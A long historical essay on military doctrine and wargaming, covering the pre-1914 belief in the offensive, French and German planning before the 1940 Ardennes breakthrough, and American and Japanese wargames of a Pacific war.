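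The attacks in Alsace and Lorraine "failed completely", according to 1914-1918-online's *Joffre, Joseph Jacques Cesaire*. *Unjustly Accused*, an article that defends Foch against the charge of having caused the disaster, puts French casualties at more than 210,000 by the end of August, after less than a fortnight of combat. They included 4,778 officers, a tenth of the army's officers. These figures cover the whole army, including the fighting on the Belgian border, so Plan XVII's opening attacks account for only part of them.

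Plan XVII was much more flexible than Moltke's plan. Joffre did not have to capture a city like Liège within days, and after the defeats he could pull his army back, move troops and counterattack on the Marne. Even so, he used his freedom in August to attack, as a decade of French teaching had prepared his officers to do. Van Evera thinks the French would have smashed the German army at the frontier if they had stood on the defensive. No one can know that, but they would have had far more men left to try.

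### Van Evera's case that the belief made war likelier

Van Evera starts from a general theory of what happens when governments think conquest is easy. He lists five dangers and looks for each of them in 1914.

Governments that believe attack has the advantage adopt more aggressive policies, because expansion looks easy and because they want buffers against neighbours who may also be planning to expand. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Alliances also tighten, so a local quarrel spreads.

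The second danger is an incentive to move first, which some people now worry about with advanced AI. On 29 July 1914 Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. The Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, hoped to mobilise in secret, and his officials were stunned when the German ambassador arrived with a red mobilisation poster. Van Evera estimates that governments usually detected a secret mobilisation within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so secrecy could gain at most two to four days. Leaders would have cared about so short a lead only if they thought it could be decisive.

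Belief in attack also makes temporary strengths and weaknesses seem more important. If conquest is easy, a government that expects to be weaker later has reason to fight now. Russia's programme of 1913–14 was meant to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote that Russia would then "crush us by the number of her soldiers". The numbers would have alarmed him less if he had thought a smaller army could hold a defended line.

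The fourth danger is reckless diplomacy, because a quick success seems worth a large risk. Early in the crisis, Bethmann Hollweg thought it would bring either a war Germany could win or a chance to split its opponents. The fifth is secrecy. Germany hid its plan to seize Liège because the plan depended on surprise, so other governments could not take into account how quickly German mobilisation would lead to an invasion.

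Van Evera also traces plan lock-in to the same belief. A staff that expects the enemy to exploit any gap will not prepare a partial deployment, because it thinks using one would be dangerous. On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Its generals then told the ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and that it would disrupt a later general one, and the ministers chose general mobilisation. Van Evera notes that Germany had apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, so the lack of a Russian plan probably did not decide the outcome.

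### What armies gained from planning to attack

Snyder argues that professional soldiers kept a doctrine their own studies called into question because attack suited armies as organisations. An attacker chooses the time and place, so a staff can plan in detail and improvise less. A promise of quick victory also brings an army money and public esteem. And soldiers have most freedom from politicians when the aim is to disarm the enemy at once, because that leaves little room for negotiation during the war. Michael Belil in The Strategy Bridge quotes Snyder as saying that armies prosper if they can convince "civilians and themselves" that wars will be short and decisive, which implies that the officers may have believed what they promised.

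Snyder's best evidence from Germany is a series of wargames. Around 1900, games had suggested that even a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912 the staff played a game in which most of the army went east, and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine before Germany could win in Russia. According to Snyder, the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side and made the German defenders unrealistically weak. If he is right, the staff steered the game toward that result. It dropped its eastern deployment within months of playing the game.

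The French army was protecting itself against politicians. In the Dreyfus affair, it had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence and then resisted clearing him, which persuaded the republican left that army officers were disloyal. The government promoted generals for their politics and in 1905 cut conscription to two years. Almost everyone agreed that men with so little training were fit only for defence, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to insist that France must attack. In 1913 they won back three-year service. *An Institutional Battle* (Esperne, 2023) also places the army at the centre of the struggle between left and right in the Third Republic.

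In the 1880s and early 1890s, while the army and the politicians trusted one another, French plans mixed attack and defence. They came to favour attack to an extreme only after relations broke down. Other changes, including a war scare over Morocco in 1911 and new terms for the Russian alliance, may also have contributed. Cosson adds that regimental officers had a practical reason to favour attack, because they had two years to train recruits of every kind and a charge is easier to teach than initiative under fire.

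Russia's two offensives came from a dispute among its generals. One group wanted to attack Germany to help France, and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both groups had powerful supporters, and no civilian could overrule either, so the army attempted both offensives with too few men for each.

### Generals who expected a long war

The main objection to this account is that many German officers did not believe in an easy war. The elder Moltke thought nobody would repeat the quick victory of 1870–71, and the leading military writers Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume expected a long struggle. The younger Moltke came to agree. Stein records that Moltke tried to build up stocks for a long war but that the Prussian War Ministry blocked him because it believed modern economies were so fragile that the loser of the first battles would give up.

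The political scientist Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, uses such evidence, much of it found by the historian Stig Förster, to argue that Germany's leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", seeking to dominate the continent and knowing that the war would probably be long and bloody. Lieber also points out that the officers who best understood this were among the most eager for war. That is a serious problem for Van Evera, who holds that expansion would have looked much less attractive to leaders who understood the defence's power. Lieber's argument is weaker where he follows Zuber in denying that Germany had a blueprint for quick victory in the west. Snyder replied in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

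The claim that there was a premium on moving first has also met serious objections, some of them from Snyder. He observes that no army thought a two-day lead would win the war. They all assembled their troops well back from the frontier to be safe from surprise, and they did not race to mobilise as soon as Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia. Even Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". Germany was also not alone in thinking in terms of windows. The 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum reports that Trachtenberg finds numerous parallels among Russian and French leaders.

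The military elite, then, was not simply deluded, and the evidence does not establish that belief in attack was a principal cause of the war. That belief may have done more to shape the war Germany's leaders chose, through the plan to seize Liège and the lack of other plans, than to make them choose it. Their fear of Russia still depended on it to some extent. Moltke knew that Germany would now suffer heavy losses if it attacked, but he assumed that a larger Russian army could overwhelm the Germans even if they defended.

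The narrower finding about doctrine holds up best. German officers disagreed about how long the war would last, whether to rely on numbers or quality, and what a modern economy could bear, but Stein finds no disagreement among them about the need for a strong offensive. Those who expected a terrible war took this as a reason to attack harder and finish it sooner. Snyder's explanation fits this better than simple ignorance does, and Förster supports it from the German side. In a passage that The Strategy Bridge quotes, he writes that the "demigods" of the General Staff could not accept that war was no longer a usable policy, because they and the whole army would have lost their standing in German society.

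## France and Germany prepare for 1940

After 1918 French officers gave up the belief in attack that had led to so many French deaths in Lorraine. They planned for another war with Germany assuming instead that a defender with enough artillery could stop almost any attack. In May 1940 the German army crossed the Meuse at Sedan on the fourth day of its offensive, and within six weeks it had defeated France.

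The Germans reached Sedan through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Luxembourg and southern Belgium. Officers in both armies had worked out beforehand that tanks could take this route. The German staff resisted the idea for almost four months before building its final plan on it, while the French high command never changed its plan to meet the danger.

### Methodical battle

The French called their doctrine "methodical battle". Senior commanders planned each action in detail and controlled it tightly. Massed artillery opened the way, and the infantry then advanced in short bounds behind heavy tanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, generals were to send the infantry forward only when victory looked overwhelmingly likely. The French chose this slow pace because it kept losses down and gave commanders time to coordinate guns, tanks and men.

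The French army expected slow battles, so it had little reason to buy radios. Small Wars Journal reports that the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, because field telephones and couriers seemed good enough. By 1940, a French general who wanted to fight faster would have lacked the equipment to do so.

*Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985), a study for the American research organisation RAND, finds only partly true the common criticism that the French prepared to refight 1914–18. The French paid most attention to 1918, when Foch let a German offensive exhaust itself and then struck back. They placed some tanks with the infantry to deal with local attacks and kept their best armour in reserve for a similar counterstroke. The historian Robert Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of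 a Mobile, Professional Army*, judges them more harshly. France and Germany each had a little over 2,400 tanks on the western front, and he blames the French for failing to mass theirs against the German thrusts.

Officers can draw overly broad lessons from a victory as well as from a costly war. Roncolato (1996), a US naval officer, warned in *Methodical Battle Didn't Work Then Won't Work Now* that American tacticians were adopting the French approach after their success against Iraq in 1991, a war he considered unique.

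### What the Maginot Line was for

France cut military service to one year in 1927–28, which left it with a small standing army and many reservists. Its planners feared that Germany's professional soldiers would attack without warning, before the reservists could reach their units. From the late 1920s, France therefore built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern frontier. The forts were meant to hold off a sudden attack while the army mobilised, and to save men for the long war the planners expected.

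The line did this job reasonably well. It ended about twenty kilometres east of Sedan, and *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* in The Strategy Bridge points out that it proved effective when troops assaulted it. Its name has still become shorthand for trusting in hardware. Ferguson (2019), an American intelligence officer, uses it that way in *The Digital Maginot Line*, a warning against relying on autonomous weapons and military AI. His comparison fits the complacency around the forts better than the forts themselves.

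One-year military service did more damage by narrowing France's options before the war. Jacobsen and colleagues find that, under French plans, the government could in practice only mobilise the whole army or do nothing. French intelligence also greatly overestimated German strength, which made a limited response look hopeless. Hitler correctly judged that France would not act against his bloodless moves from 1936 onwards.

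### The advance into Belgium

The French commander, General Maurice Gamelin, meant to fight in Belgium, as far as possible from France's northern factories. Belgium was neutral and would not let his troops in until Germany attacked. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster 2023) describes how Gamelin's plan grew. In September 1939, Plan E would have taken the French and British armies to the river Escaut. Plan D, in November, would have taken them another 65 to 95 kilometres east, to the river Dyle. In March 1940 Gamelin added the "Breda variant", which would send the French Seventh Army on into the Netherlands. Under Plan E, much of that army had been in reserve near Reims, within reach of Sedan.

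Shuster thinks Gamelin was preoccupied with counting divisions. Advancing into the Low Countries would keep Britain in the fight and add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his own. With them, the Allies had 151 divisions to Germany's 135 in May, but many of the best Allied divisions were far from the main German attack.

All three versions rested on the assumption that the main German attack would cross the plains of central Belgium. General Georges, Gamelin's deputy in the field, objected that the Breda variant took away his reserves and that the Germans might strike the centre instead. Gamelin replied that he could not abandon the Dutch. In the autumn he had himself mentioned a possible German move through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but nobody raised it in the decisive Allied talks that November. On 10 May, as the Germans attacked, he asked Georges whether he could see anything else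 to do. Georges could not, because the Allies had prepared no other plan.

### Prételat's exercise of 1938

In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was to command the Second Army around Sedan if war came, ran an exercise on a German attack through the Ardennes. The attackers had seven divisions, four of them motorised infantry, and two tank brigades. The French defence collapsed. Prételat concluded that the Germans would need at most sixty hours to reach the Meuse and one more day to cross it.

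The French general staff believed that an attacker would need five to nine days to get through the Ardennes and at least two weeks to reach the Meuse. Gamelin called the region "Europe's best tank obstacle". In 1940 the Germans reached the river in 57 hours and crossed it the next day.

Senior officers had wondered whether to publish the result, in case it damaged morale, and Prételat gained a reputation for pessimism. He pressed for better defences in December 1938 and had a programme of work ready by April 1939, but the builders had hardly begun when war broke out. A hard winter then stopped them pouring concrete. In March 1940 a report to Gamelin described the defences at Sedan as "entirely inadequate". In April the general now in charge there asked for four more divisions to work on the defences, but did not get them.

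By 10 May the sector had 103 bunkers, most of them unfinished. The division holding it consisted mainly of reservists over thirty, who had spent more time on construction than on training. When one lieutenant ordered firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, his superiors confined him for fifteen days.

The exercise was run only once, and Prételat had an obvious interest in showing that his own sector needed more troops. His estimate came within three hours of the truth partly by luck. But even if his superiors doubted it, the gap between his three or four days and the staff's two weeks was reason enough to run the exercise again with somebody else in charge, or to keep a reserve behind Sedan in case he was right.

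### Five versions of Plan Yellow

On 27 September 1939, with Warsaw taken, Hitler announced that he would attack in the west. His leading generals opposed this and wanted to wait for the Allies to attack. The army staff's first plan, code-named Yellow, was similar to what Gamelin expected, but its fifth version was completely different. The dates and main features come from *The Planning and Conduct of the German Campaign*, a British official account based on captured German documents.

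| Version | Main attack | Armour for the Ardennes sector |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1939 | Through Belgium and the Netherlands, with most tanks in the north | Not the main effort |
| 29 October | Through Belgium, on both sides of Liège | No armoured divisions |
| 15 November | As before, with a smaller thrust to Sedan | Two armoured divisions |
| 30 January 1940 | No important change | No important change |
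| 24 February | Through the Ardennes to Sedan | Most of the armour |

General Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the army group facing the Ardennes, and his chief of staff, Erich von Manstein, wanted the change. On 31 October Rundstedt wrote to the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, that the existing plan would only push the Allies back to the river Somme. He argued that to win, Germany had to cut them off from the river, which meant putting the main effort in the south. Brauchitsch turned him down repeatedly that winter. He also refused to pass Rundstedt's long memorandum on to Hitler, acting much like what Janis called a mindguard. Franz Halder, the chief of the General Staff, had Manstein transferred to command an infantry corps based in Stettin. *Manstein and Sichelschnitt*, on The History Reader, describes the transfer as a way to get rid of an irritant.

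Hitler had been thinking about Sedan since October without knowing of Rundstedt's proposal. He insisted on sending some tanks there but had not seen that the whole attack should go that way from the start. On 17 February Manstein, who was about to take up his new post, dined with Hitler and other officers and explained the idea. The next day Brauchitsch and Halder proposed shifting the armour south.

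The German command structure therefore suppressed dissent much as the French one did. One dissenter reached Hitler because Hitler was already dissatisfied with the plan and because there was time. Hitler had ordered the attack for November and then for 17 January, but had called it off both times, the second time because of the weather. If it had gone ahead on either date, the Germans would have sent most of their armour into the part of Belgium where the Allies expected it.

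In January a German aircraft carrying parts of the plan made a forced landing in Belgium. The German staff did not change the plan as a result, but the papers probably helped Germany later by confirming what the Allies already believed. Gamelin ordered the Seventh Army towards Breda on 12 March, seventeen days after the Germans had changed their plan to put the main attack at Sedan.

### What the staff games contributed

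The first German war game on the Ardennes took place between Christmas and New Year at Zossen, near Berlin. Vego (2012) recounts in *German War Gaming* that Halder's deputy directed it. Colonel Ulrich Liss, head of the intelligence department for the western armies, played the Allied side and had to decide as an enemy commander would. French planning in 1940 assumed a single German move, and the French had nobody comparable to play the Germans.

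Officers ran a separate planning game on the march. They used maps and aerial photographs to work out the capacity of every road, the parking places and the distances between vehicles, so they could see where each column would be at any time. Vego says the Zossen game showed how effective a thrust through the Ardennes would be. Yet a month later the staff issued the fourth version of Plan Yellow with the main attack still in Belgium.

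Halder attended two more games, on 7 and 14 February. Both indicated that sustaining an attack at Sedan would probably require additional forces, and the final plan gave Rundstedt more than he had asked for. The games probably influenced Halder, who had earlier opposed Manstein's idea, but Hitler was pressing for the same change by 13 February, and it is unclear from the official account whether Hitler had heard about the first game. German officers taught that a wargame never proves a plan right or wrong and that its result is only an example.

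In the spring the Germans used war games mainly to rehearse. General Heinz Guderian, whose armoured corps was to cross at Sedan, rehearsed the crossing in a game with the airmen who would support him. On 13 May his superior, Ewald von Kleist, arranged a different kind of bombing with the air force at short notice. The new orders reached the squadrons too late, so the airmen flew the attack they had rehearsed. Guderian reissued his orders from the game with a new date and time.

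The Germans did not fix every fault that their rehearsals exposed. On 24 April General Georg-Hans Reinhardt played through his corps's march and found that it would have to overtake Guderian's corps by passing through another formation's sector, which he thought irresponsible. Four days before the offensive, further changes left him with only two roads.

Many German commanders still doubted the plan. Rundstedt questioned the choice of Sedan after aerial photographs seemed to show strong fortifications there, but photographic specialists found that the strongpoints were half-built and empty. Kleist wanted to cross farther west and wrote to Guderian about it in April, but Guderian ignored him. After crossing the Meuse, Guderian drove on to the Channel, which his tanks reached on 20 May. He later claimed that nobody had told him what to do after the crossing. *Victory in the west 1940 accident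 or design* (Quarterly Review) quotes the German historian Günter Roth, who says that Guderian's drive went against Halder's instructions and that the army's leaders had not planned a "Blitzkrieg". The leaders had changed where they would attack more than their view of how fast an army could move.

### Two explanations of doctrine

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, the political scientist Barry Posen tests two theories on Britain, France and Germany. According to organisation theory, armed forces protect their routines and independence, so they seldom innovate unless outsiders make them. According to balance-of-power theory, civilian leaders pay more attention to their armed forces as foreign threats grow, and impose changes on them. Posen draws on both theories but finds the second more useful.

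The German case fits Posen's theory well, since Hitler repeatedly overruled a cautious staff. Jacobsen and colleagues find that most senior German officers had drawn much the same conclusions from the First World War as the French. France fits less well. It faced the greatest threat, yet its prime minister, Édouard Daladier, gave Gamelin complete freedom over the plan. The theory explains France's defensive posture better than its failure to innovate. France could not fight Germany without allies, and planning an attack might have lost it British support.

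In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier argues that armies do not naturally prefer to attack. In her account, civilians set limits on an army, such as the length of conscript service, and the army's own culture determines how its officers respond. French officers thought that men with one year's training could only defend prepared positions under close control. Before 1914 the army had escaped a similar limit by winning back longer service, but after 1928 it had to plan for one-year conscripts.

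The German army of the 1920s partly supports Kier's argument. The Versailles treaty limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks, but the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, trained his officers for a war of movement. But his soldiers served for many years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of culture from that of length of service.

Douglas Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that the French and British doctrines were sound enough but the two armies failed to carry them out. The Strategy Bridge article makes a similar case from the fighting at Gembloux in Belgium, where French troops who could manoeuvre as their doctrine prescribed more than held their own in mid-May. But the Germans attacked at Gembloux where the French had expected them to, and a slow, centrally controlled method works best against an attack in the expected place.

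### Was the defeat an intelligence failure?

The historian Ernest May (2000) argues in *Strange victory* that Germany's success needs more explaining than France's defeat. Germany's forces were measurably weaker than those of France and its allies, even in tanks, and its senior generals all saw the attack as a gamble that was unlikely to succeed. In his view, the Allies lost mainly because they misread German intentions. French intelligence had many clues that the attack would come through the Ardennes, but nobody put them together.

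Some of these clues were quite specific. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, French intelligence reported on 13 March that the Germans were gathering bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg, and two days later that more tanks were arriving opposite Luxembourg and southern Belgium. But it had even more reports pointing to an attack through Switzerland. Gamelin had split his headquarters in January, and there was no clear arrangement for combining the information.

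Jacobsen and colleagues add that Hitler's opponents in the German army passed accurate information to France, which made the French too confident that they could tell what Germany was planning. The repeated alarms of that winter then made it harder for them to notice that the plan had changed.

Other historians put more weight on doctrine. According to History of War's review of Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*, he argues that the interwar French army prepared for a repeat of the later stages of the First World War and did not expect a fast-moving battle. On this account, with better intelligence the French would have known where the attack was coming but still been too slow to stop it. The failure of their counterattacks at Sedan from 15 to 17 May, through delay and confusion, supports this. Shuster also doubts that Gamelin would have listened to a warning in the spring, after months of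 preparing timetables for Belgium.

May's case is strongest on the reserve. Gamelin could have kept the Seventh Army near Reims, where he had first put it, without reforming the army or accepting every report about the Ardennes. Even a slow army would have had a much better chance with a strong reserve behind Sedan. A French Army (2019) study of interwar training likewise holds that the plan made the army's existing weaknesses critical, because the advance into Belgium left no significant reserve to meet an attack farther south. It also stresses that the Germans took a great risk in the Ardennes.

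## American and Japanese wargames for a Pacific war, 1919–1942

The German staff played its Ardennes games in the last months before the attack. By then, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, had been gaming a war against Japan for two decades, and American planners changed their war plan during those years. In the summer of 1941, a group of young Japanese officials gamed the same war from Japan's side, acting as a mock cabinet. The Japanese government went to war less than four months after the officials finished.

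### The games at Newport

The college taught mid-career officers, usually for a year, and games took up much of that time. The games used the navy's colour codes, in which the United States was Blue and Japan was Orange. A campaign was a closed game, like *Kriegsspiel*, in which two staffs of students moved their fleets over charts of the Pacific. In battle games, players moved model ships across a floor marked in squares, and each move represented three minutes. They wrote down their course, speed and targets, and the umpires used printed tables of guns, ranges and armour to work out how much speed and firepower each ship had lost.

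The historian Michael Vlahos counted more than three hundred games that officers played at the U.S. Naval War College between 1919 and 1941. Japan was the enemy in well over a hundred, including nearly all the large campaign games.

War Plan Orange, the US Navy's plan for fighting Japan, was based on the expectation that Japan would attack the Philippines, then an American colony. In its early 1920s versions, the battle fleet would gather at Hawaii, steam about 8,500 kilometres to the Philippines as soon as it could, and beat the Japanese fleet there. The garrison at Manila would have to hold out until then.

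Players who sent the Blue (American) fleet across the Pacific to the Philippines repeatedly ran into the same problems. Japan governed the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which lay across the route, and Orange (Japanese) players used them as bases for submarines, aircraft and destroyers. Blue's fleet could not leave behind its slow oilers and repair ships. No dock west of Hawaii could take a damaged battleship, so a hit that would have meant a few months' repair near home could mean losing the ship. Suppose Blue set out with fifteen battleships against Orange's nine, the numbers the naval treaties allowed from 1930, and lost or sent home five on the way. It would reach the Philippines with ten, against a fresh fleet close to its own ports. Even if Blue won there, it would have nowhere nearby to repair its ships.

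Each class brought new players with new ideas about the route, so one bad admiral or unlucky roll could not explain the result. By the mid-1930s players commonly seized islands in the Marshalls and Carolines first, built bases there and expected a long war. Planners in Washington had made a similar shift. Their 1934–35 revision of the war plan made the Marshalls the fleet's first objective, and they could not promise a date for relieving Manila.

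The games were only one reason American planners gave up the dash to Manila. A 1922 treaty forbade the United States to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, which made a fleet base there unlikely. Earl Ellis, a Marine officer, had written a plan for capturing island bases in 1921, before most of the games took place. Edward Miller's history, *War Plan Orange*, treats the plan mainly as the work of staff officers in Washington. But many of those officers had attended the Naval War College at Newport, where they saw the dash to Manila fail in games before they had to debate it in writing.

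The planners understood that under the slower plan the fleet would arrive far too late to save the garrison in the Philippines, but they could do little about it, and the army stayed. The last large American force there surrendered in May 1942, after five months of fighting.

Chester Nimitz, who studied at the Naval War College in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet from December 1941, said in 1960 that officers there had wargamed the conflict in so many ways that nothing in it surprised him except the kamikaze suicide attacks of its last year. This is fair for the overall course of the campaign, in which his forces advanced through the Gilberts, the Marshalls and the Marianas with floating supply bases moving up behind them. In the 1920s Nimitz had also introduced the fleet to a circular cruising formation from the games, and carrier groups used it throughout the war.

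The wargames at the Naval War College in Newport anticipated much of the fighting poorly. They did not prepare the fleet for the attack on Pearl Harbor. In August 1942 Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in a night action off Savo Island, helped by torpedoes with a longer range than American officers thought possible. Submarines in the games mostly scouted or attacked warships, but in the war American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost and did as much as any battle to ruin its economy. Many players had worked towards a great gun duel between two lines of battleships, which never took place. With more than a hundred games played, parts of them were bound to resemble the war, and a victorious admiral looking back would remember those parts.

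### A cabinet of students

The Total War Research Institute was a small school in Tokyo that the Japanese government founded in the autumn of 1940 to study how a country directs its economy and people in war. Its first class began in April 1941 with about three dozen officials, officers and company employees, most in their early thirties. That summer they formed a mock cabinet, with a diplomat, Akira Chiba, as Foreign Minister and a lieutenant-commander as Navy Minister. T. Sasaki, who played the head of the Bank of Japan, actually held that post from 1969. Prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial later translated the mock ministers' reports as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*.

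The trial transcript of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946) describes the rules. For secrecy, the players used letters for countries: A was the United States, B Britain, D the Soviet Union, E the Dutch East Indies and X the Axis powers. Japan was N, or "Blue Country". Lieutenant General Yuzuru Iimura supervised. His staff announced a situation, the cabinet reported what it would do in the coming weeks, and the staff criticised the measures and announced the next situation. The students spent the first two periods on policy and war plans. From the third period, representing August 1941, they simulated governing, taking about two days to play each month.

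| Imaginary date | War and diplomacy | At home |
|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | Cabinet plays for time with the United States | Rice ration of about 315 grams a day |
| September | Cabinet declines a German request to join a war on the United States | Government takes control of private shipping |
| October | Cabinet decides to invade the Dutch East Indies after 1 December | Share prices slump, and savers make runs on banks |
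| November | Invasion begins early, on the 15th | Clothes rationing |
| December | Japan attacks the Philippines on the 20th | Air raids on Kyushu; ration cut to about 285 grams |
| January–March 1942 | Operations against Malaya and Singapore | Air raid on Tokyo |
| April–October | Victory in a great naval battle; dispute over war with the Soviet Union | Fuel and labour run short, and seamen leave their ships |

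The student playing the War Minister pressed for action in almost every period, and his colleagues kept hesitating. In October they argued until midnight over when to invade the Dutch East Indies, could not agree, and took both proposals to the Liaison Conference, where the cabinet met the Supreme Command. Chiba wanted to send the Dutch an ultimatum first, but the Supreme Command objected that it would reveal the plan. After the invasion, the ministers of war, navy and foreign affairs urged the government to strike first at the United States and Britain, but it still held back. In December, according to the War Minister's report, the cabinet accepted the Premier's plea for caution. The Supreme Command then obtained a decision for war at the Liaison Conference anyway.

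The Institute's staff seem to have played the Supreme Command themselves and fixed much of the story beforehand. Their programme lists, month by month, the resolution to attack the Philippines, the measures against an air raid on Tokyo and the resolution to go to war with the Soviet Union. The cabinet could delay war, but the programme left it little room to avoid one. So the students' war with the United States is poor evidence that the real war was unavoidable, and the game's close match with real events, in which Japan attacked on 7 December, is less surprising than it looks.

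The game is more informative about the war's effects on Japan. By the staff's account, the invasion captured 443,000 kilolitres of oil and fuel, but the Dutch destroyed many of the installations. The captured oil and fuel would have lasted about forty days at the 400 tons an hour that the real navy reported burning that October. Requisitions and sinkings cut the capacity of Japan's civilian shipping to 3.3 million tons a month in December. Capacity recovered to between 4 and 4.5 million tons after the services released some vessels, but rice imports from Indochina and Thailand were still half the expected amount.

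In the game, American carrier aircraft raided Tokyo on 25 January 1942. The student running the Metropolitan Police counted 32,000 houses destroyed and 137,000 victims, of whom 70,000 went to relatives or friends and the rest to school buildings. The cabinet heard a figure of 172,000. Other ministers dealt with burnt-out banks, lost property registers and a bomb on the Navy Ministry. American bombers launched from a carrier reached Tokyo in April 1942, but there were only sixteen for the whole country and they did little damage. Heavy bombers based in the Marianas caused destruction on the scale of the game in 1945.

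The last dispute in the game was over whether Japan had the supplies to fight the Soviet Union as well. American submarines and aircraft were attacking from Soviet bases in the Far East, and the attacks grew worse even after the Japanese fleet had won its great battle. The Supreme Command wanted war with the Soviet Union, which meant doubling the plan for raw materials. In July 1942 several ministers said that the country could not do this. The War Minister admitted that he was "not fully confident of success" and suggested making peace between Germany and the Soviet Union instead, but he changed his mind after talking to the Supreme Command. By his account a Liaison Conference finally chose war, but the cabinet's own summary and Chiba's report record no decision.

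The Soviet Union never lent the United States such bases and stayed out of the Pacific war until August 1945. But the students were right about a danger that Japan's admirals tended to neglect. In the game, Japan won the decisive battle at sea but kept running out of ships, fuel and men.

### Did the students forecast defeat?

In Japan the game is famous for the Institute's reported conclusion that Japan would lose any war with the United States. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a post on a personal blog, repeats this usual account and dates the conclusion to late August 1941. The writer Naoki Inose made the story well known with a 1983 book that drew on the memories of surviving students. In his telling, the class presented its findings to the real cabinet on 27 and 28 August, and the War Minister, Hideki Tojo, listened and took notes. Tojo then told them that this was only a desk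 exercise and that real wars went differently. He said Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904, but it had won. He also said the students had left out the unexpected, and he told them not to talk about their results.

The surviving documents fit this account less well. Neither the mock ministers' reports nor the parts of Iimura's closing critique that the prosecution read out in court contain a forecast of defeat. In the critique, dated 28 August, Iimura called it a failure to have aimed at avoiding war with the United States and Britain in the early rounds, and regretted that the cabinet had not decided on war at the start of December. But he also told the students that they had treated the declaration of war too lightly in November and should have looked for a last means of avoiding it. He approved of the "sincere attitude" in their estimate of Japan's strength, but wanted them to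 study the whole length of a war.

The prosecution chose its excerpts to show that Japan had prepared for aggression, and it left out many paragraphs. The verdict that Japan would lose may have been in another paper or a spoken briefing, or after 1945 the students may have remembered their growing alarm as a finding. Given the estimates of shipping and supplies, many of them probably did think Japan would lose. Tojo's answer is known only from memory, so his exact words are doubtful, although officers at the time often appealed to the 1904 war with Russia.

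The game was not official advice either. Colonel Kazuo Horiba, a former staff member, testified that the Institute was a place of training, that games took up about one month of its year, and that neither the General Staff nor the cabinet used its work. He had good reason to play down the games, and the court's president told counsel that Horiba had contradicted his own affidavit.

Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, gives the Institute nearly the opposite role. He writes that its studies calling for an invasion of the Dutch East Indies in November and attacks on American and British territory in December gave impetus to the strategy the army and navy had agreed on by mid-August. But the trial exhibits he cites are the papers of the game, so he seems to have read the players' moves as recommendations. The students were also still playing in mid-August, and they handed in their reports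 on the 23rd. The two staffs did consider taking the Indies first, as the students had done in the game, but rejected the idea because it would leave American and British bases behind the advance. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of the post-war Japanese monographs, describes the Institute as a research body with no advisory role. The game probably had little influence on the decision in either direction.

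### What Japan's leaders already knew

Tojo could have heard most of the bad news elsewhere. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July 1941 and stopped selling oil soon afterwards. On 29 July Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, reported that the country would exhaust its resources if nothing changed. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, told the Emperor that Japan had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, gives the figures behind these warnings: the United States made ten times as much steel as Japan, which supplied 7 per cent of its own iron ore and oil and none of its rubber or bauxite, the ore for the aluminium in aircraft.

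The army had also commissioned its own research. In 1940 Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru of the Army Ministry assembled a group of economists to compare the war economies of the main powers. He recruited Hiromi Arisawa, a Marxist facing trial for his politics, to lead the work on Britain and the United States. In the summer of 1941 the group reported that the United States could meet both its own needs and Britain's and still have a surplus. It also found that Germany was near the peak of its strength and would weaken unless it gained Soviet resources. Arisawa recalled after the war that the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, praised the research, said that its conclusions went against national policy, and ordered every copy burned.

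Makino Kuniaki, a historian of economic thought, found surviving copies of the report in libraries and doubts that it was suppressed. In a 2018 book, he points out that the gap between the two economies was common knowledge and that magazines discussed it openly. The report also named shipping as the Allies' weak point, so a reader who wanted a way to win could hope that German submarines would sink ships faster than the Allies built them.

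Makino explains the decision to go to war with prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As the choice looked in the autumn of 1941, if Japan did nothing, it would run out of oil in two or three years and have to give in without a fight. If it went to war, it would very probably suffer a far worse defeat, but there was a small chance that Germany would beat the Soviet Union and Britain, and that the United States would then lose heart and make peace. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, yet 92 per cent took it. People who see only losses ahead tend to gamble on avoiding them altogether. On this view, a gloomier forecast from the economists could have made war more attractive,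 because it made waiting look like certain ruin.

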